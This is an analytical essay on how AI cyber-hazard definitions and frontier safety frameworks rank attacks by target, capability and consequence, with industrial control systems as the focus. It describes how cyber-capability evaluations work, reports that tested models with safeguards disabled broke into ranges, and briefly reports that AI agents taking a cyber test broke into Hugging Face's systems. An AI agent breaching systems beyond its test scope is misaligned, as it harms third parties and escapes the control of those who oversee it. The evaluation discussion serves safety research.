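# Critical infrastructure and industrial control systems in definitions of AI cyber hazard

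## Industrial control systems and the way AI cyber hazards are defined

AI developers, legislators and standards bodies publish definitions of the harms they want advanced AI systems not to cause, and these usually include cyberattacks. The definitions normally have levels, so that a company has heavier obligations if its model is capable of worse attacks. To decide which attacks are worse, some writers single out those on critical infrastructure, meaning the assets, systems or services (such as power, water and hospitals) that a government has declared essential to security, the economy, health or safety. Others consider only how capable the attacker is, regardless of the target.

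A definition of AI cyber hazard that ranks attacks by harm has reason to place an attack on a water plant above an attack on a retailer that demands the same skill. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, quoted in McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), would plainly rank the water plant higher, because a breached billing system costs money, while a breached treatment plant can make people ill or send untreated sewage into a river. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told Congress in July 2025 that an adversary might exploit similar weaknesses in both kinds of system even though the consequences differ (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026). If the weaknesses are similar, a definition that ranks attacks by skill has no reason to separate the two.

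### Office computers and plant computers

Information technology (IT) means computers and networks that handle data, such as email, billing and patient records. Operational technology (OT) means hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. A 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, lists factory and utility equipment, building automation, transport systems and the card readers on office doors as examples. The main kind of OT is the industrial control system (ICS), the set of controllers, sensors, operator screens and networks that runs an industrial process. *What is operational technology (OT)?*, an explainer in the trade magazine WaterWorld, notes that employees may lose their email when an office computer goes down, whereas pumps can stop and storage tanks can overflow when an OT system fails.

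Ordinary businesses and critical infrastructure both use IT and OT. A retailer uses OT for refrigeration and ventilation, and a water company uses IT for billing. Kim Zetter, a journalist and author of a book on Stuxnet (the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges), told the same congressional hearing that industrial controllers open prison cell doors, time traffic lights, raise bridges and hold food at pasteurising temperature. NIST finds OT in all sixteen sectors that the US government lists as critical, though much more in some than in others. A tier for "attacks on critical infrastructure" would therefore cover different attacks from a tier for "attacks on industrial control systems", and a drafter has to choose between them.

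### One control loop in a water plant

An ICS does much of its work through control loops. A small town, for example, might pump treated water up into a tower and let gravity carry it to the taps. A sensor in the tower measures the water's depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and commands equipment in a repeating cycle. The PLC holds a program and target values called set points. The program might start the pump when the depth falls below four metres and stop it at six. The PLC compares each reading with those figures and, if a change is due, sends the pump a command. When the pump runs, the water rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. NIST calls the pump an actuator, a term for any valve, breaker, switch or motor that acts directly on the process. Control loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds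 to minutes.

An operator monitors all this on a screen called a human-machine interface, which shows the depth and the state of the pump and lets the operator change the set points. Where towers and pumping stations are spread across a district, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers the readings in a control room and sends commands back by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. Some hazardous processes, for example in chemical plants and refineries, also have a safety system, often with its own sensors and logic, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

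The PLC acts on whatever readings and set points it holds. A false reading or an altered set point therefore makes the pump run incorrectly, which a corrupted billing record cannot do by itself. NIST's list of possible OT incidents follows from this: altered commands or alarm thresholds, false information on the operator's screen, and interference with the safety system.

In July 2026, attackers targeted the OT of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, as Stengle and Tucker reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026). The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) named PLCs among the targeted devices, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the pump at the treatment plant stopped. McLaughlin reports that residents drew on a reserve tank while workers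 took over from the failed control loop and ran the pump manually. The flow returned within a couple of hours. A rule that always ranks attacks on water plants above attacks on retailers would rank this one above an attack that shut a retailer's tills for a month. That is a reason to be cautious about such a rule, although the attack would have done more harm in a town without a full tank.

### Safety first, slow repairs and the link to the office

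Security staff in an ordinary company worry first about keeping data secret and accurate. In a plant the priorities change, because a missing water-level reading can empty the tower, while a stolen one harms almost nobody. *What Every Operator Needs to Know About Operational Technology Cybersecurity* (Mustard and Schultz, 2023) ranks availability first for water operators, then data integrity, then confidentiality. NIST puts integrity beside availability and human safety above everything else, and calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Locking an account after a few wrong passwords makes sense on a payroll system but could be dangerous on the screen an operator needs in an emergency. Restarting a machine, the standard remedy in an office, may not be an option in a process that has to run continuously.

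The same priorities slow repairs. Before an operator installs a software update on OT, both the vendor and the operator need to test it thoroughly, and the operator may have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. NIST puts the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for IT, so some plants run operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. Many older devices also lack encryption, error logs or password protection, and have too little memory to add them. Searight writes that the manufacturer has to certify any fix for the small computers that open valves and dose chemicals, that the plant may have to go offline to install it, and that sometimes there is no fix.

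For AI, the slow repair cycle is probably the most important of these differences. A browser maker can send a fix to most users within days, but a flaw in a controller may stay open for years, so a model that speeds up the discovery of flaws would give attackers a longer-lasting advantage there. Faster patching would not have helped much in Minnesota, though. By McLaughlin's account, the attackers seem to have picked unprotected devices on the open internet, some still using factory passwords, which takes very little skill from a person or a machine. Such neglect is partly due to money. Lee estimated that about 5 percent of security spending goes to OT and the rest to IT. He called the figure anecdotal, and he sells OT security, so it is best read as a rough impression.

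Plants were once much harder to reach because early control systems were separate from other networks and used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols. Owners then adopted standard computers and networking, partly because managers wanted to see production figures from the office and engineers wanted to do maintenance remotely. Zetter recalled reporting in 2013 on a researcher whose automated scan found 30,000 internet-connected systems that required no login, including two New York hydroelectric plants. EPA's *Assessing if a Water & Wastewater System has Operational Technology* (2024) tells utilities to consider even equipment that is only "occasionally connected" to a network. NIST recommends barriers between office and plant networks, such as firewalls, a buffer network, or gateways that pass data in only one direction.

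Where those barriers are weak, an intruder can get most of the way to the pump with ordinary IT skills, but the last stretch is different. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that the few attacks that reach machinery are distinguished by whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. If so, "equally skilled" in the comparison with the retailer needs care, because switching off an exposed pump takes less skill than robbing a well-run retailer, while damaging a plant on purpose takes a kind of knowledge that the robbery does not.

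### What a hazard definition does

A hazard definition names a risk domain, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons, and sets severity tiers within it. It also specifies what a developer must do or refrain from doing once a model reaches a tier, with stronger duties or safeguards at each higher tier.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discusses two cybersecurity tiers, High and Critical. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September 2026. Models at that tier require stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections, and planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first.

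Under such a scheme, the developer assigns a tier to a model, usually before the model has been used in any attack, so most of the evidence comes from tests. A drafter who wants a tier for infrastructure therefore needs to specify which test result would show that a model has reached it. A test on a simulated office network can establish whether a model is able to take over an office network, but not whether it could make use of access to a programmable logic controller (PLC).

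Several kinds of institution write these texts or contribute to them. Developers set out their tiers in frontier safety frameworks, published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A developer can revise its own framework, whereas a statutory definition binds the companies it covers until legislators amend it. Regulators may add codes of practice that explain how to comply. Standards bodies such as NIST supply terms and lists of security measures that others can use. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute build and run tests that indicate which level of a scale a model has reached.

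Their documents share some security vocabulary. An exploit is code, or a sequence of inputs, that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner has not allowed. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. A hardened target is a system whose owner has closed the easy ways in and added defences. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or AI agents practise attacks and testers measure how far they get. The institute has described its ranges as chains of machines, services and flaws in which the attacker starts with access to the network and no defenders are at work. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control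 system.

### The position in late 2026

Frontier models now find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected general software. Astra did so against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in OpenAI's assessment, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp rise in success against current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaw. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into its hardest range in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the range simulates a corporate network, that no security team was watching it, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Fewer tests on industrial equipment have been published. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CritBench*, found that existing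 evaluations overwhelmingly cover IT, and wrote 81 tasks set in simulated electrical substations to help fill the gap. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, followed an AI agent through a 48-hour industrial security competition. On the AI Security Institute's industrial range, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the IT sections (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A newer version then finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). All three industrial tests predate Astra's release.

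## Ranking severity by target, by capability and by consequence

OpenAI described the danger of AI-assisted hacking in two ways within a week. On 27 August 2026, it joined Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter about coming attacks, which focused on likely targets such as hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). On 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it announced that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, a measure of the model's skill. A drafter can also rank attacks by the harm they do, which depends on both the target and the model's skill.

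### What each ranking requires

Target-based severity ranks a hazard by the system under attack. This requires an ordered list of targets, with power grids above retailers, for example, and knowledge of which system the attacker has picked. Nobody knows the target until someone plans or carries out an attack. A developer may learn of it early if a user names it in a prompt, but a model awaiting release has no target yet.

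A capability-based ranking rates a hazard by what the AI model can do, regardless of the target. Testers can measure this before release by giving the model tasks of known difficulty. A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, since a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out one way of fixing the difficulty of a task. Irregular, an AI security company, scores whole attack scenarios on a scale where a newcomer to security research could manage anything below 4 and only top experts could manage 9 or more. The people who design a test split the scenario into steps and score each step on five skills: finding flaws, writing exploits, reconnaissance, avoiding detection and deceiving people. They do this before any model attempts the test. If a step draws on two skills, with scores *a* and *b*, its difficulty is

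ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1)

so the harder skill sets most of the score. Skills at 3.0 and 1.9 give 3.2, and two skills at 3.0 give 3.7. The same formula combines the steps into a score for the scenario, and a sixth skill, planning, adds up to two points. Irregular applied the method to a ten-step imitation of a Russian espionage group and got 5.4, in the medium band, although no single step scored above 3.4.

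The score does not depend on whose network is attacked. Those ten steps would score 5.4 at a foreign ministry or a shoe company with the same defences. Irregular also leaves out anything that requires physical presence, and none of its six skills is knowledge of an industrial process. It judged that no seventh skill was basic enough to justify the extra complexity. That seems reasonable for espionage, but in an attack meant to wreck machinery, what it leaves out may be the hardest part.

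Consequence-based rankings order hazards by the harm that results, such as deaths, losses or hours without service. Investigators can count these after an attack, but any estimate made beforehand depends on assumptions about the attacker, the target and the defences.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a forecast of harm to choose which risks to track and a capability test to set the tiers. OpenAI tracks a risk area only if it sees a plausible route to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Cybersecurity qualifies, and OpenAI separates its High and Critical tiers by what a model can do.

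### Chance of success and size of loss

The expected harm from an attempted attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the loss if it does. Capability mainly affects the chance, and the target mainly affects the loss. Suppose attackers have a weaker and a stronger model and can choose between a retailer and a well-defended water company. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

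| Attack | Chance of success | Loss if it succeeds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, retailer | 20% | £10m | £2m |
| Weaker model, water company | 1% | £200m | £2m |
| Stronger model, retailer | 60% | £10m | £6m |
| Stronger model, water company | 5% | £200m | £10m |

A target ranking puts the weaker model's attack on the water company above the stronger model's attack on the retailer, although the first attack's expected harm is a third as large. A capability ranking orders that pair correctly, but it ranks the stronger model's two attacks equally even though their expected harms are £6 million and £10 million. The example also assumes that the water company has much better defences than the retailer. Many small water utilities have worse defences, as the Minnesota attacks showed, and the target ranking would do better for them.

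In practice, capability and target each affect both numbers. A target's defences change the chance of success, and a skilled attacker may do more damage once inside. Capability also changes how many attacks people attempt, a point Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made in November 2026. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne attributed the danger to long-tolerated flaws that attackers can now find and exploit at enormous scale, and not to new kinds of attack. If the stronger model let criminals try 100 retailers for every water company, the expected harm in the example would be £600 million from the retail attacks and £10 million from the attack on the water company.

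Multiplying the two numbers can also give a small chance of a disaster the same score as a large chance of a nuisance. A government that would spend more to avoid the disaster has a reason to give the target more weight than it gets in that score.

### Six test cases

The ratings in the next table are illustrative too. "Capability" there means the skill that a person would need without AI help.

| Case | By target | By capability | By consequence |
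|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Default-password access to a village water controller | High: control equipment in an essential service | Low: no flaw to find | Usually low: few customers, and staff can often run the pump by hand |
| 2. A chain of zero-days against a browser | None yet: usable against almost anyone | High: several unknown flaws in a hardened product | None until use, then anything from one stolen account to a foothold in a ministry |
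| 3. Ransomware on a hospital group's records | High by sector, lower by type of equipment | Low to medium: criminals already have the methods | High: cancelled treatment for days or weeks |
| 4. A self-spreading exploit in widely used software | Undetermined: whoever runs the software | Medium to high: harder if the flaw is new | Potentially very high, and difficult for its author to limit |
| 5. A mathematical weakness in widely used cryptography | None yet, though most sectors rely on it | Very high: new mathematics | No known attacks so far; later harm depends on how fast users switch |
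| 6. Manipulation of a safety controller at a chemical plant | Very high: the equipment that prevents accidents | High: knowledge of the controller and of the process | Anything from a plant shutdown to many deaths |

The village controller and the browser chain rank in opposite order by target and by capability. Real cases suggest that the harm from compromising such a controller can be small. In *Proposed Government Metric Impacted People Days*, industrial security specialist Dale Peterson (2024) scored incidents by multiplying the number of people affected by the number of days they were affected. He gave a score of zero to two American incidents, in Aliquippa, where attackers compromised a water system's control equipment, and in Muleshoe, where a tank overflowed for a couple of hours. Drinking water remained available throughout both. A related attack in Erris, Ireland, left 160 households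 without water for two days, or 960 impacted people days at three people per household.

The low capability rating for the village controller is probably right if the rating is meant to measure what an AI model adds. Irregular suggests treating its difficulty score as a measure of uplift, the gap between what people could do alone and what they could do with the model. An attacker who needs only a default password gains little from a model. The gain would be larger if the model let one person reach thousands of such controllers in a day, but a score for breaking into one controller would not reflect that.

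The hospital attack would fall under a tier for critical infrastructure but not one for industrial control systems, because it would stop treatment through the hospital's office computers and leave its control equipment alone. Peterson proposes scoring such outages by multiplying the average number of patients treated each day by the length of the outage in days. A hospital group that treats 2,000 patients a day and loses ten days would score 20,000, about twenty times the figure for Erris. The metric gives a postponed check-up the same weight as a delayed emergency operation, so it is a poor guide to deaths.

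The browser chain, the self-spreading exploit and the cryptographic weakness pose a more basic problem for target-based tiers, because a model could become able to produce all three without anyone having chosen a victim. A drafter could address this by counting every system the model's work might reach. But hospitals and power companies use browsers, so nearly any serious hacking ability would then count as an infrastructure hazard, and the tier would no longer distinguish between models.

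Case 5 is a real event. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Even so, both companies moved their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Anyone ranking by capability could rate the discovery at once, but the harm depends on whether attackers find the same weaknesses before everyone else has switched.

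Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The attacks would rank near the top by capability but at the bottom by consequence, because neither affected any system in use.

Only the chemical plant rates high or potentially high in all three columns. It is the easiest case for supporters of an infrastructure tier, though a capability tier would also cover it if the tests included industrial equipment. Researchers have also tried merging the scales. *An evaluation framework for industrial control system cyber incidents* combines sophistication and consequences into a single threat score for each of six malicious programs, including Triton, which attackers wrote to interfere with safety controllers.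 Stuxnet scored highest and Irongate lowest. The score is useful for comparing past attacks, but a developer testing an unreleased model can only guess at the consequences it depends on.

### Four meanings of "critical"

Security specialists call a software flaw critical if it scores at least 9.0 out of 10 on the current versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, lists the severity bands in *Vulnerability Metrics*. The score describes the flaw, not the organisation that has it, and NVD cautions that it does not measure risk. When a publisher gives no details of a flaw, NVD assumes the worst and rates it critical, with a score of 10.0.

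Irregular's difficulty bands resemble those of CVSS and can be confused with them. Being easy to exploit raises a flaw's CVSS score, other things being equal, but an easier attack gets a lower score from Irregular.

"Critical" means different things when applied to software, sectors and model capability. Under NIST's 2021 definition for US federal agencies, software is critical because of the powers it has on a computer or network, such as running with elevated privileges or controlling access to data. NIST's list of critical software includes web browsers. A critical sector is one that a government counts as critical infrastructure, such as water or energy. OpenAI's Critical tier is a level of model capability, although its description also mentions "critical systems".

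A case can be critical in some of these senses and not in others. The village water controller belongs to a critical sector, and its default password may count as a critical flaw because anyone could exploit it. For the same reason, an attacker does not need a model at the Critical tier. The browser chain affects critical software and may require a highly capable model, but it belongs to no particular sector.

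Organisations also use "critical" for their own priorities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* give email as an example of a critical service. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023), a guide to protecting industrial sites, tells teams to start from the critical functions that make up an organisation's purpose. A shoe company would presumably count shoe production among them. A clause on "attacks against critical systems" could therefore cover almost any business unless the drafter defines "critical".

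### Severity scales outside AI

National cyber agencies were rating incidents long before AI developers had tiers, mainly to decide who should respond. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) lists six categories. Category 6 includes attacks on individuals. Category 1 is a national emergency, in which an attack causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or to deaths.

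The British categories rank incidents mostly by consequence, but they place essential services one category above a large organisation at the same degree of harm. A serious impact on essential services falls in Category 2, while a serious impact on a large organisation falls in Category 3. A "considerable risk" to either, without the impact, falls one category lower. It is less clear where a village water supplier belongs, since an official could treat it as part of an essential service or as a small organisation, and an attack on a small organisation is normally Category 5.

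CISA's American scale gives the target a more explicit role. Its analysts rate an incident on eight attributes and take a weighted average. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, this gives a score from 0 to 100 and then a colour-coded level from Baseline to Emergency. Some of the attributes measure harm, such as the loss of a service or the difficulty of recovery. Another is where in the network defenders saw the intruder, with an ordinary business network at level 2, programmable logic controllers at level 6 and safety systems at level 7. An intruder in a safety system therefore adds more to the score than one in the office network, even before doing anything. This makes sense during an emergency, because responders usually know where the intruder is before they know what harm will follow.

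The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, rates incidents after the harm has occurred. Its scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), which is the reverse of the NCSC's numbering. techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* lists the two main factors as financial impact and the number of British organisations affected, and says the centre aims to finish its assessment within 30 days. The centre put the 2025 attack on the retailers M&S and Co-op in Category 2, at a cost of £270 million to £440 million, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*.

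An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in the same year reached Category 3. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that it harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, many of them through the supply chain. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, describes it as the most economically damaging cyber event in British history and says it shut factories for over a month. A target ranking that put every power company above every car factory would have underrated the attack. Yet its cost of about $2.5 billion is around an eightieth of $200 billion, the lowest amount that OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" could mean.

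*Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* (Peterson, 2026) gives a similar result on another scale. Scorers rate an incident's severity, reach and duration from 1 to 10 each, multiply the three numbers and divide by 100. Jaguar Land Rover gets 3.7, between the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid (2.9) and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline (3.9), while Muleshoe gets 0.0. Peterson and colleagues introduced the score in February 2026 to help the public judge incidents that, according to Control Global's *OT cybersecurity*, the media often sensationalise.

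Multiplying the ratings can give a low score to a deadly incident at a single site, such as the chemical plant. An explosion there that killed dozens of workers might rate 10 for severity, 1 for reach and 5 for duration, for a score of 0.5. Peterson gives the same score to the incident at the Oldsmar water plant in Florida, where nobody was hurt. Averaging the three ratings for the explosion would give a score above 5. Peterson intends the multiplied score for the public and politicians, not for plant owners, and it would be a poor basis for a tier meant to prevent deaths.

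Safety engineers also rate events by consequence, but they take near misses seriously. Peterson (2026), in *Solving the What Is the Threat to OT Systems Problem*, proposes adapting the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, a four-tier scheme that refineries and petrochemical plants use for safety events. In the adapted version, Tier 1 covers attacks that caused serious harm, and Tier 2 covers attacks that could have caused it if the attacker had had the skill and intention. Peterson thinks most incidents that make the news belong in Tier 3, because something would have prevented serious harm even if the attacker had had both. Counting Tier 2 incidents would show how much danger there is even in years when little damage occurs.

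Oldsmar shows how much analysis the distinction requires. The reported incident involved a command to raise the level of lye in the water from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, though Peterson doubts it was a real hack. Whether the command could have hurt anyone depends on whether the controller would have rejected the figure, how fast the pump could run, how much lye was in the tank, whether an acidity sensor would have stopped the pump, and whether staff would have tested the water in time. A single barrier that the attacker could not defeat would put the incident in Tier 3. A more skilled attacker might defeat some of these barriers, so even a rating by consequence depends partly on capability.

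A plant's engineers can answer those questions about their own equipment, but an AI developer setting tiers before release cannot answer them for every plant that a user might attack. The developer has to assume how well the barriers would hold, and that assumption can determine whether almost every break-in at a water plant looks like a potential disaster or almost none does.

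## What AI developers' cyber thresholds say about infrastructure

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds don't mention power grids, water systems or industrial equipment. Microsoft's mentions critical infrastructure as an example. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, but both Anthropic and OpenAI give attacks on such systems as a reason to worry about AI hacking.

### The wording in force in late 2026

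METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version, numbered 3.4, in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a document that previously had a slightly different name. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but OpenAI repeated its Critical threshold almost word for word in September 2026.

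| Developer | Threshold | Ranks mainly by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks from start to finish | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Consequence |
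| Microsoft | Significant uplift for "highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure" | Consequence, with a target as an example |
| Meta | General rule: a substantial contribution to a scenario "potentially sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome" | Consequence |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in this policy | Not applicable |

None of these thresholds ranks by target alone. Three rank by consequence, which the developer has to estimate before release.

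Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company makes that estimate. Its staff studied several examples of high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate what each step cost the attacker, and considered how far AI might reduce those costs. The result depends heavily on which attacks they choose. Suppose an attack on a chemical plant costs £2 million, of which £500,000 pays for breaking in and £1.5 million pays for engineers who understand the process. A model that makes breaking in 90 percent cheaper would save the attacker less than a quarter of the total, but it would save 90 percent of the cost of an attack that consisted entirely of hacking. Including an industrial attack would therefore show testers how much of the work remains for the attacker even with a good hacking model.

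The company also recommends a level of protection against theft for any model that reaches the threshold. The level for cyber is lower than the one for models that can automate AI research. The company argues that automated defence and "social adaptation" would limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefit of stronger security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation. This argument is less convincing for industrial controllers, which are slow to repair, than for browsers.

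Google DeepMind has a second kind of tier, called a Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but not severe. It has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for cyber, though it may add more. A cyberattack that left one city without water for a week might fit such a tier, since the harm could be significant without being severe.

Microsoft comes closest to an infrastructure clause, but the word "including" makes infrastructure only an example. A model that gave significant help with highly destructive attacks on retailers would also meet the description. Microsoft then rates the risk to national security or public safety as low, medium, high or critical, so the rating depends on harm to the public, whatever the target. Naming infrastructure may still influence which attacks its testers consider first. Under Meta's similar rule, a power grid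 matters if one of the company's catastrophic scenarios involves one.

### OpenAI's change from "all software" to "critical systems"

OpenAI's wording has changed more visibly. The December 2023 beta version of its framework had four cyber levels (OpenAI, 2023). A Low model helped attackers only with minor tasks such as translation. A Medium model saved skilled operators a large share of their time, for example by doubling their speed. A High model could produce valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation given a detailed strategy. A Critical model could find and exploit zero-days "across all software projects", or devise and carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal.

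Taken literally, "all software" includes the programs inside every programmable logic controller, so a model would have had to succeed against industrial equipment as well as browsers to be rated Critical. No tester could have checked every program, however. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels and replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems". The new wording is much easier to test, but a model can now be rated Critical without being tested on any industrial controllers.

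The word "hardened" also excludes much of the equipment that runs essential services, such as the exposed devices in Minnesota. A model could break into any number of these devices without showing that it could defeat hardened systems. The lower High tier might cover such a model, because one way to reach that tier is to automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, whether or not the target is hardened.

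The meaning of "critical systems" is less clear. If it meant critical infrastructure, the Critical tier would depend partly on the target and would require evidence about power companies or hospitals. In September 2026, OpenAI summarized a Critical model as one that can exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems", without mentioning what the systems do. A reading closer to NIST's idea of critical software, which includes browsers, fits that summary better. The framework would be easier to apply if OpenAI confirmed that reading.

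OpenAI mentions industrial systems in the column that explains the risk behind its Critical threshold. In 2023 it wrote that exploits for all software "would" lead to catastrophe through the hacking of "military or industrial systems" or OpenAI's own infrastructure. In 2025 it changed "would" to "could" and kept the same examples. It also kept "all software" in the explanation but removed it from the threshold, so the explanation now describes a more capable model than the threshold requires.

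OpenAI argues that exploits can lead to access and access to catastrophe, but its threshold measures only the first step. To cause thousands of deaths at a chemical plant, an attacker with access would usually also need to know how to make the process dangerous and how to get past the safety system. OpenAI in effect assumes that someone with a Critical model could manage this. That assumption is cautious for a model that is very good at hacking but knows little engineering, since the model reaches the top tier anyway. It is not cautious for a model with modest hacking skills that could help an insider or a lucky intruder turn existing access into physical damage.

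OpenAI's rules would complicate adding a separate industrial capability. The company tracks a risk area only if it can build tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have achieved it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in, say, 2021. Logging in to one village pump with a default password fails that condition. Helping a single person sabotage hundreds of different plants might meet it, but someone would first have to design a convincing test.

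In December 2025 OpenAI added industrial intrusions to its description of the High tier. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High as covering the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems and the ability to give meaningful help with "complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects". It also reports that OpenAI's models had improved at capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their success rate rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

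This explanation is broader than the framework in one respect, because a model can help with an operation without automating it. It might cover the modestly skilled hacker with engineering knowledge. But its wording is "enterprise or industrial", so evidence about offices is enough, and "industrial intrusion" could equally mean breaking into a manufacturer's email or its machinery. The explanation also appeared in a blog post and did not amend the framework. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

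### The Astra designation and its evidence

OpenAI's next models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at the High level until Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

At the Critical level, the framework's guideline for cyber is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its tightened controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning.

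OpenAI was already being careful because AI agents taking one of its cyber tests, ExploitGym, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. According to the announcement, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Known flaws may appear in a model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In that test, Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while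 producing much less text. It also discovered and used two unreported flaws.

The third set came from experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective barriers and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI obtained its results with the access it gives approved security professionals, and the version for ordinary users is more restricted.

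These strong results fit the first half of the Critical threshold well. They support the word "many" less directly, because the products OpenAI described were a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. Extending the results to "many" systems assumes that success against some of the best-defended software in general use would carry over to other hardened products, which seems reasonable for office software. The three sets of results provide much less evidence about the second half of the threshold, which concerns novel attacks carried out from start to finish, but a model only has to meet one half.

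None of the results in the announcement came from industrial equipment, but they have some bearing on infrastructure because water companies, hospitals and many control-room computers use browsers and ordinary operating systems. An attacker with Astra's skills would have a better chance of gaining access to those machines. A test on V8 does not show whether Astra could then work out how to disrupt the physical process, such as which valve to close.

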